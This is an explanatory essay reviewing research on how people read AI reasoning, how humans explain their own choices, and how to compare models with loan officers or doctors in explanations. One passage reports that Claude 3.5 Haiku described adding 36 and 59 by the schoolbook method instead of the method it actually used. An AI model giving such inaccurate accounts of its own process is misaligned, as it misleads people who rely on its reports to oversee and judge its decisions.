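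When people saw both arguments, their ratings of correct answers fell by 0.75 points on one set of questions and 0.65 on another. Ratings of wrong answers hardly moved, rising by 0.05 and falling by 0.17. On the first set, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0, so people became worse at telling them apart. Even a supporting argument on its own lowered the ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody takes the trouble to argue that an obvious fact is plausible, listeners start to wonder whether it is more than plausible. (The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other raters, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

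People who saw only the answers to the exam problems did little better than guessing, so their judgment could hardly get worse. It could get much worse on the everyday questions, which they could already judge using common knowledge, such as what a bedroom is for. This suggests including the case against an answer only for readers who can't judge the answer themselves.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

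A loan officer may know that the missed payment in an applicant's file was the bank's clerical error. The model doesn't have this information, so the officer should be more willing to overrule it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether reading a model's reasoning makes people less willing to overrule it when they have information it lacks.

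The study's 752 participants played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they saw the same ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. Personality fit counted for more than either education or experience in the formula that determined who should be hired. Participants made their own decision on each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for every correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single paragraph of it, and one saw several paragraphs.

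When participants had the extra information about a candidate, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with longer reasoning. The difference between seeing reasoning and not seeing it is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, at less than one changed decision per person over 20 candidates. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference, so a bank could not solve the problem by shortening it.

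The extra rating improved decisions in every group, but less for people who saw reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as people relying less on what they knew when they saw reasoning. That is probably part of the explanation, but the groups also started at different levels of accuracy. In the first phase the AI was more accurate than the participants, so people who agreed with it more did slightly better and had less room to improve.

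The study also did not use the model's original reasoning text, which the researchers considered too long. For the longer version, they had a language model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the decision, in the style of someone working things out on the spot. In one example, the case against a candidate is that the company had turned down a past applicant with a better education and the same experience. This sounds sensible and does not mention personality fit. The result is therefore better evidence about polished, one-sided reasons than about raw reasoning with its doubts and false starts. However, a software supplier would probably show a loan officer polished reasons too.

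People still deferred too much to the AI, even though they had committed to their own decision before seeing its decision and knew which rating the AI didn't have. A bank should not expect a training session about the system's blind spots to prevent this on its own.

### Errors that readers miss

Reasoning that leaves out personality fit contains no false statement, so the gap is hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how hard flaws are to notice by deliberately damaging a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, made one statement contradict another, or inserted a detail that wasn't in the picture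 or the description.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Necessary step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people reported an error, so that is the baseline for the other rates. A missing step raised the rate by only 24 points, less than half as much as a contradiction did. People who didn't notice an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning.

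Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that Park and colleagues had not altered. They appeared in roughly 56–68% of the texts from six models. One of the six models labeled the faults, and two people spot-checked the labels. An explanation of a credit decision with this fault might cover the applicant's job and missed payment but leave out her savings.

Whether readers liked the conclusion influenced how they judged the reasoning. Only 4% of participants found fault with sound reasoning when the verdict matched the one most people had given, compared with 27% when it didn't. The more dangerous effect was on bad reasoning, where people noticed 55% of contradictions when the verdict was the usual one and 82% when it was not. A loan officer who already dislikes an application may therefore miss flaws in the case for refusing it.

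Phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt" also reduced the share of people who reported an error, from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, but they did not raise trust. A company that only surveyed its customers about trust would miss the drop in error reporting.

The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone skimming a letter at home isn't asked to look for errors, so ordinary readers probably catch fewer. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. And because everyone in the study saw some reasoning, it can't show whether seeing it made them better or worse at judging the verdict.

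### The formats people prefer

A company may well choose how to display reasoning by asking customers which version they like. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the version people prefer is also the one that best exposes errors. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them the same problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. The original solutions were all correct, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them.

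| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Reported an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with no reasoning requested | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

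The participants' favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, and plain steps were the best. The participants also seem to have misjudged their own performance. They most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating an error and for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

The preference was slight, however, since the difference between 26% and 22% of 50 people is two people. Each participant judged each format once in the error task, so the rates of 7.7% and 19.2% may represent only about two and five false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a mistake in one version could have stood out because it didn't match the others. Lim and colleagues show that a preference survey is a poor substitute for an error test, but their study is too small to establish that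 plain steps are the best format.

Other experiments found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed reasoning for people to check, with self-contained steps and links showing which steps depended on others. Eighty people used either this version or ordinary reasoning to check answers, half of them wrong, to school-level word problems. They rated the new version more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary text, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason the new version didn't help is that it was about three times as long.

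In the exam study, people rated the one-sided explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, with 83% of responses in favour, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the one-sided explanation could not have shown how the AI reached its answer, because a different model wrote it afterwards without seeing how the first one worked. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. A customer's remark that an explanation "really helped" is therefore weak evidence that it improved their judgement.

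### What to show readers and what to tell them

Reasoning is worth showing when the reader can check it against something else. An applicant can check a sentence about a missed payment in March against her bank statements, and a doctor can look at the part of the scan that the text describes. A juror usually has nothing to check the reasoning against, so the program's record on similar cases is more useful to her, particularly if an expert can explain how often the program is wrong and in which direction.

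Readers who must decide whether to follow a recommendation should see, next to it, what information the model lacked. The hiring experiment suggests that telling them once, beforehand, is not enough. A bank could also have the officer write down any relevant fact missing from the file and, if the system has a place for it, rerun the application with that fact included. None of these studies tested this, but it deals with the missing information directly and does not depend on the officer resisting a persuasive explanation.

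Adding the case against an answer is most useful when readers can't judge the answer themselves, errors are fairly common and accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. The case should consist of facts about the particular decision, rather than a warning such as "The model may have made an error", which applies to every decision. For example, if a bank has run the same application 100 times and 30 of the runs ended in approval, that is a specific reason to doubt a refusal. If the bank has looked for such reasons and found none, it is better to say so than to have a language model invent some.

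Readers also need to know what kind of text they have in front of them: whether it is the original reasoning, a summary or a justification that another program wrote later. Because missing steps are so easy to overlook, a list of the facts that the decision should have taken into account will probably help more than a general warning to read carefully. A note to a loan officer might read:

> The system recommends refusal. The reasons below are a summary and may leave out something that mattered. Before you decide, it would help to check that they mention the applicant's job, savings and payment record, and to compare each with her file. The system did not have access to anything she told you in person. The system recommended approval in 30 of 100 runs of this file.

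The wording is deliberately flat and avoids terms like "clearly" and "carefully considered". If the explainer also compares the reasoning to a pupil's working, they should add that the comparison is limited because a teacher could do the sum themselves. They could say, "These steps are useful if you can check them, but if you can't, their tidiness is no reason to trust the answer more."

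## Comparing a model with a human decision-maker

People who have to defend an unexplained AI decision often point out that human experts can't always explain theirs either. A chess master may see the right move at a glance, and a doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before any test confirms it, and neither may be able to say how. Listeners accept this easily from people, so the comparison makes an opaque model seem much less strange.

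Comparing a model to a chess master can show that skill doesn't guarantee an ability to explain. The master's years of practice stand for training, her chosen move stands for the model's output, and her coach stands for the developer, who trained the model but still can't say why it produced that output. But a chess master's results are public, so anyone can see that her unexplained moves tend to win. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so comparing its model to a chess master implies a record of success that the model may not have.

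### How well people know their own reasons

Much of the scientific support for the comparison comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which borrows a demonstration from the psychologist George Miller. People who are asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. (An explainer can use this example too, though not with someone who thinks that chatbots look up their answers in a database.) Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether people can explain their choices and judgements any better, since they readily give reasons for those.

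In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later responded to simple requests, such as to name a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

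People also give credit to things that had no influence. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. Everyone in this group said that the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

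Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes. Their explanations should therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 fits this description, since it gave the method children learn at school instead of the one it had used.

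These studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds a philosophical objection, that readers of the stockings study confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and settled on one, even if she doesn't know what made that pair seem better. She may therefore understand much of her own thinking, but the argument doesn't help a loan applicant, who needs to know what caused the refusal.

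### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In a later experiment, people explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In 3 of 15 trials, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study that summarises the results, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by features that only the swapped-in face had.

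The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues connected it to Nisbett and Wilson's article. They thought the article was famous but that no research programme had continued its work.

Recent evidence suggests that people notice some swaps without reporting them, so "blindness" may be the wrong word. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 people, who each made 30 choices. The researchers swapped the picture in 8 of these and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, pupils widened more after a swap whether or not the person mentioned it, and people later admitted to noticing swaps they had not reported. Some of the comparisons rest on very few people (only 11 in the first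 experiment had data for unreported swaps), but it is plausible that many participants noticed something odd and were too polite or too unsure to object.

Which account is right matters little to someone explaining an AI decision, because under both, people fluently gave reasons for choices they had not made. If Grassi and colleagues are right, some of them knew they had not made those choices, and their explanations were more like the press release drafted after the decision than an honest mistake.

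### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Most people think they know how a judge or a doctor decides, but they seem to overestimate how much they know.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this in three online experiments with about 400 people each. The decisions were whether a defendant would reoffend, how well a job applicant had done in a video interview, and whether an MRI scan showed disease. Half of the participants read that a human made the decision, and half that an algorithm did. Everyone rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some participants gave the rating straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they couldn't.

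| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who gave ratings immediately said they understood the human much better than the algorithm. Among those who first tried to explain, the gap was much smaller for the judge (0.19 points) and the radiologist (0.33). It was still 0.80 points for the recruiter, possibly because many adults have had a job interview and know something about what recruiters look for. The ratings measure how well people feel they understand, so a lower rating after trying to explain suggests that they had overestimated their understanding.

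Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another human does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some people that predicting reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the opposite. The first group gave higher ratings of how well they understood a judge (4.64 compared with 3.76), but the two groups gave similar ratings for an algorithm (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of a radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for people who had not.

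In five experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, 2021) found the same illusion in medicine, and found that it makes people more reluctant to use an algorithm than a human provider. A poster on an earlier version of the research (Cadario, 2020) gives figures for skin cancer detection. After people tried to explain how a doctor examines a skin scan, their rated understanding fell from 5.08 to 4.52. For an algorithm, it fell only from 3.99 to 3.83. Only the fall for the doctor was statistically significant (Boston University, *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services*, 2020).

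A single diagram closed much of the gap. One version showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. In the two experiments on the poster that used such diagrams, the doctor's lead over the algorithm in rated understanding fell from 1.10 points to 0.08 in one and from 0.70 to 0.22 in the other. People also became more willing to use the algorithm. In a field test on Google, 6.36% of people who saw an advertisement for a skin-cancer app clicked on it when it mentioned that the algorithm checks a mole's shape, size and colour, compared with 3.29% when it mentioned only that the algorithm checks moles.

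A company selling a bad app could presumably get similar results with an equally clear diagram. These measures cover how well people feel they understand the app and whether they would use it, but how much people should rely on it also depends on how often it is right. A comparison with a trusted profession carries the same risk. If a bank says its model works like an experienced loan officer, an applicant may feel she understands the model because she feels she understands loan officers.

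The experiments suggest a simple precaution, which is to ask the listener, before making the comparison, how she thinks a loan officer weighs a missed payment against a steady job. If she can't say, she is better prepared to hear that the model's decision is also hard to follow. This takes only a minute, though nobody seems to have tested it in a real conversation with an applicant.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

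If human decisions are opaque too, it may seem unfair to demand explanations of a model that nobody demands of an official. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argued that this is often a double standard. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes them as saying that the thinking behind human choices is "far from transparent" and that people are often mistaken about their real motives. Peters calls this line of reasoning the equal opacity argument. It goes roughly like this:

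1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and they give plausible reasons afterwards.
2. Others generally accept those reasons.
3. Software can produce after-the-fact reasons for a model's decisions that are no less accurate.
4. People should therefore accept the software's reasons too, without demanding a full account of what happened inside the model.

Peters disputes that the two kinds of reason are equally good. When a person gives a reason, she also commits herself to it. If a recruiter rejects someone for lack of work experience and the next day hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because people expect such criticism, they tend to make their later decisions fit the reasons they have given. A reason that was inaccurate at first can therefore become accurate over time.

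A program like LIME does not change the model it explains. In Peters's example, a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation program attributes the prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation stays wrong for every later defendant unless a person notices and corrects it.

Some of Peters's evidence comes from choice blindness. In follow-up studies, people who had defended the swapped-in photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people into thinking they had taken the opposite view on a policy. Many accepted that view as their own, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for their supposed opinion.

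This supports Peters's claim that people live up to the reasons they give. It also casts doubt on whether those reasons are accurate, since these people became committed to a choice they had never made. Self-regulation also comes too late for the first person affected. If an officer refuses an applicant because of her accent but cites a missed payment, the applicant has received a false reason, even if the officer treats missed payments consistently from then on.

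Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's. He does not claim that they always are or that people are more accurate, and he acknowledges that he knows of no study directly comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh took a stronger position in a 2022 article subtitled *for a double standard of transparency*.

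### Testing the argument on a refused loan

The equal opacity argument is easier to judge when an officer and a model have both refused the same applicant, the one with a steady job, no savings and a missed payment. The officer might say she refused because of the missed payment.

The officer may be wrong about why she refused the loan. If a missed payment did influence her, Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to report it correctly, because it is noticeable and an obvious reason to refuse. But she would probably mention it even if it had made no difference, just as the students mentioned their mother's detergent. The bank could check her explanation against her past decisions. If she refused 60 of 100 applicants with a missed payment and 58 of 100 similar applicants without one, missed payments hardly affect her decisions. So the argument is right that her word alone isn't enough, though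 she has less room to be mistaken than someone choosing stockings if her bank has a written lending policy.

People accept unexplained decisions from humans less readily than they would have to for the argument to hold. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* report three surveys, of about 200 people each, that asked how far a decision-maker should have to explain its decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. For sentencing, the average score was 5.79 for an algorithm and 5.17 for a judge. For recruitment, it was 5.66 for an algorithm and 4.73 for a recruiter, and for medical scans, 5.77 for an algorithm and 5.43 for a radiologist. People wanted more explanation from algorithms, but they also wanted it from humans, whose scores were all above the midpoint of 4.

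A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a missed payment would carry that reason over to later applications as a commitment. If a program attributes a model's refusal to a missed payment, the explanation does not make the model treat missed payments consistently in future. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text can influence that answer, but the model does not normally carry the reasoning over to the next applicant's file.

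The bank, however, can commit itself to the stated reason by adopting it as a rule, checking the model's decisions against it and overruling those that don't fit. Peters compares a single person with a single system and sets aside combinations such as a bank and its model, but applicants normally deal with such combinations. He also mentions the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's objection that human decisions take place within institutions, whose norms and checks can make up for one person's limitations. A lender could apply similar checks to its model, and it is reasonable to ask whether it has.

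Even if the officer and the model were equally opaque, that would not be a reason for the applicant to accept less from the model. The bank could treat them equally by checking its officers more carefully, which would help her more than arguing that everyone's reasons are unreliable.

The best argument for relaxing the demand is accuracy. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds opaque but more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, replies that the greater accuracy is the important part. People trust judges partly because becoming a judge takes a long, competitive process, and a solid record of good decisions could earn an algorithm similar trust. The lender should therefore publish its algorithm's record, if one exists, before objecting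 to a double standard.

### Where the comparison fails

#### Errors in unexpected places

It is unsafe to assume that a model that can do a hard task can also do an easy one of the same kind, though people normally assume this of each other. A patient who trusts a doctor to diagnose a rare disease doesn't worry that the doctor will miscount the patient's fingers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

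The best five models answered 96–98% of these easy questions correctly on a single try, but models and people tended to make errors on different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on questions about pictures (84%), while the models did best on the mathematical questions (98%) and worst on the pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so tasks that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. The two groups didn't answer exactly the same questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

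A bank's model might correctly calculate whether an applicant can afford the repayments over five years but misread one digit on a photograph of her payslip. If the bank has told her that the model is like an experienced officer, she will probably question the calculation rather than the digit. Seeing the figures the model took from her documents would help her more.

#### One fault, many applicants

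Suppose 50 loan officers share a lender's applications equally, and 1,000 applications a year include an unusual type of payslip. An officer who always misreads that payslip will affect about 20 applicants a year. If one model handles all the applications and has the same fault, it will affect all 1,000. Officers can also share mistakes, particularly if the same person trained them, but all 50 are unlikely to misread the same line.

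Asking another model may not help as much as asking another doctor. In one set of four closely related questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions together drew only 11 wrong answers. Running the same model again may not reveal the fault either. Kelly and colleagues scored models on whether they answered four related questions correctly four times each. On average, about half of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score came from questions it got wrong on all six attempts.

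The exam includes only simple questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things. It is still good evidence that different companies' models can share a blind spot. Once the lender finds the fault, though, it can correct it in one place and rerun all 1,000 applications.

#### Hunches with different origins

A doctor's hunch may have begun as explicit reasons. Peters points out that experts often learn rules slowly and consciously, then practise until the judgement becomes automatic and they forget the steps. A radiologist who can't say why a shadow worries her may once have learned the signs from a textbook, and a colleague with the same training can often reconstruct her reasons.

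A program that reads scans may never have had such reasons, because it learned its own patterns from the data. These could include the mark that a particular scanner prints in the corner of each image. But experts can also absorb prejudices during training without noticing, as Peters acknowledges. The important thing is being able to recover and check the reasons behind the hunch, which is often easier with a profession that has textbooks.

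#### Nobody to hold to account

If a consultant misses a tumour, the patient's family can ask her to explain the mistake and apologise. Her employer can retrain her, and a professional body may stop her from practising. If a program misses the tumour, the hospital can stop using it, which protects later patients, but the program has no career or reputation to lose and can't take responsibility for the mistake. Peters's argument depends on this difference, because people stick to their stated reasons partly to avoid criticism.

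Calling a model a "junior colleague" or a "digital loan officer" can hide who is responsible for its decisions. A loan applicant may complain about the model when she should be complaining to the manager who approved its use. Anyone who compares a model with a person should, in the same conversation, name a real person or department and say what they can change.

### A test that works only on the machine

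The bank can rerun the model on the same file with one answer changed, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment. It can't do this with a loan officer, because she will remember the first version and may well guess what the bank is testing.

This is why Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups. They could show that position influenced the shoppers as a whole, but not whether a particular woman chose the right-hand stockings because of their position. The bank can answer that kind of question about an individual applicant, running the model repeatedly if its answers vary.

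Someone who says that the model is no more opaque than a person therefore overlooks one advantage of the model, which is that the bank can test its decision as often as it likes, even if the decision comes without reasons. An officer can give reasons, but nobody can properly test them on that one decision. If the bank has never tested the model's decision, it can't use the officer's limitations as an excuse.

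### Does human-sounding wording mislead people?

Some critics object to any wording that gives a machine human traits, even "the model decided", arguing that it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident false statements, may suggest that the model has experiences. Critics fear that such impressions make people worry needlessly about their jobs, or help persuade the police to rely on face recognition. Others worry that children and people who are ill may come to trust a system too much.

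Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that this argument assumes that wording changes how readers see AI. They tested the assumption on 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

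The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed for harm, whether they expected AI to replace doctors and teachers, and whether they thought humans might lose control of AI. They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did.

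With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would equal human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence weakly favoured an effect on that outcome, favoured no effect on seven others, and was inconclusive on the rest.

The researchers gave 97 of the 815 participants articles about the dangers of AI instead, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as clearly less positive. They also became less confident in safety testing, but the questions on that topic differed before and after the reading, which might explain part of the change. An article's content seems to matter more than whether it described AI with verbs suited to a person or a machine.

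This is a reason not to worry too much about a stray "it decided" in a letter, but it doesn't settle whether human comparisons are safe. Participants read for well under an hour, whereas people meet such language every day, and human-like metaphors for AI were already becoming more common in the survey by Cheng and colleagues. The study also measured opinions about AI in general, not what an applicant concludes about her own refusal or how people react to a chatbot that calls itself "I". A comparison such as "our model is like an experienced doctor" makes a much more specific claim than a human-sounding verb, so it may well have effects this experiment could not detect.

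"The model gave your application a score of 45, and our policy is to refuse anything below 60" is as easy to read as "the model decided to refuse you", and it makes clear that the bank set the limit.

### Wording that uses the comparison

The human comparison works best for a listener who finds it suspicious that a useful system can't explain itself. It should come after the facts about the person's own case, and its limits should cover whatever would change what the listener does next. In a letter about a refused loan, those are where to look for mistakes and whom to ask for a review:

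> We would have approved your loan if you had savings. We know this because we ran your application again with one answer changed at a time, which we could not have done with a person's judgement. The model gives a score without reasons, and in that one way it is like an experienced loan officer who senses a risk but can't say exactly why. But it makes different mistakes from a loan officer. It can do a difficult calculation correctly and misread a simple figure, so we have enclosed a list of the figures it took from your documents for you to check. A model can't take responsibility for a decision, so our head of lending is responsible for this one and can review and change it.

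A doctor can say something similar to a patient in a few sentences:

> The program flagged this area of your scan, but it can't show us why. I sometimes have a feeling about a scan that I can't fully explain either, but I can go back over it with a colleague, and I answer for what I decide. The program can't do either of those things, so I have looked at the scan myself, and you and I will decide together what to do next.

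## Testing an analogy on the people it is meant for

Someone who writes a letter comparing a model to a cake or a loan officer already understands the point, so they can't easily judge what a stranger will conclude from the comparison. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, who produced most of the direct evidence on analogies in AI explanations, expected analogies to help people use a model's advice but found in experiments that they didn't.

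### Why expert opinion is a poor test

If a bank asks a few expert colleagues which analogy is best, they may hardly agree, as He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) found in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*. The researchers paid 100 crowd workers to write six analogies each by filling in the blanks of ready-made sentences. The analogies explained how strongly something in a picture supported a program's answer. One worker wrote, in effect, that a fireplace is as rare in a bedroom as a dog in a fish tank.

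Five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning then rated a sample of 294 analogies. The researchers measured how far the experts agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.14 for helpfulness, so the experts disagreed 86% as much as they would have by chance. It was only 0.03 for how familiar the everyday objects were, and it was highest for grammar, at 0.64. One analogy compared the rarity of lemon in high-calorie food with the uselessness of hair for recognising a human. On a scale from 1 to 5, two experts rated its helpfulness 5, two rated it 1, and one rated it 2.

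These figures come from only 22 analogies that all five experts rated, and the ready-made sentences produced some strange comparisons. Experts might agree more about carefully written drafts. Even so, one manager's approval of a letter is weak evidence that applicants will understand it.

### Analogies for signs of skin cancer

He and colleagues next tested whether analogies help people decide when to follow an AI system's advice. They asked 280 people to judge whether the skin marks in 14 pictures were benign or malignant. Participants answered alone, then saw the system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong for four of the 14 pictures.

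The system based its advice on visible features, and the researchers gave some of these neutral names, such as "Streaks - type 1", so that the names would not give away the answer. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- the advice alone;
- the advice with a short label for each feature, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence";
- the advice with a plain statement, such as that these streaks are a definite sign of malignancy, so their absence suggests a benign mark;
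- the advice with the plain statement and an analogy, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird;
- the advice with the plain statement and a button that revealed the analogy.

The researchers measured appropriate reliance in cases where a person's first answer differed from the system's advice. The first two columns of figures cover only those cases.

| Shown with the advice | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Correct final answers |
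|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 32% | 63% |
| Short label | 49% | 48% | 64% |
| Plain statement | 70% | 35% | 65% |
| Plain statement and analogy | 54% | 39% | 62% |
| Plain statement, analogy on request | 58% | 43% | 63% |

People who read the plain statement switched to correct advice 70% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the same statement followed by an analogy. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The analogy seems to have undone most of the benefit of a statement that people could already follow.

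People who saw the plain statement resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, and He and colleagues warn that the statement may also have encouraged them to accept it. But people who saw the advice alone resisted wrong advice slightly less often, and these differences could easily be chance. Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and all of them did worse than the system, which was right 71% of the time. The plain statement therefore has better support than the analogies, but it did not clearly lead to better decisions.

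Of the people who always saw analogies, 24.5% found them helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could ask for them. People who found the analogies unhelpful most often complained that they could not connect the everyday example with the medical one. Others thought the analogies were unnecessary, and one participant wrote that they were "essentially saying water is wet".

The beak comparison could also lead a patient to conclude that a mark without streaks isn't malignant. All birds have beaks, so an animal without one is not a bird. But a feature can be a definite sign of malignancy without appearing in every malignant mark.

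Analogies might work better in other settings. Each picture came with four to seven explanations, so people who always saw analogies could be shown one 56 to 98 times. The researchers picked each analogy at random from those in a stock of 37 that expressed the right strength of evidence. This is a fair test of software that attaches stock comparisons to its output, but a doctor can choose a single comparison for a particular patient and ask whether it makes sense.

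### Comparing a model's accuracy with a weather forecast

The same researchers had already tried using analogies to explain how often a model is right. In the main experiment of *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people decided whether to approve ten loans, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also learned that the model was 75% accurate. A third group read that figure with a comparison to the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

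The analogies did not improve appropriate reliance. People who read them made the right decision on 48% of the loans, compared with 55% for people who saw the figure alone and 54% for people who saw neither. The model was right about seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

He and colleagues think people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people who made similar decisions without advice were right only 43% of the time. A comparison with something that often fails may have drawn attention to the model's mistakes and made people's own judgement seem safer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how good participants thought they were. It also implies that people who read the analogies followed the model less often, but the measures of this showed no clear difference between groups.

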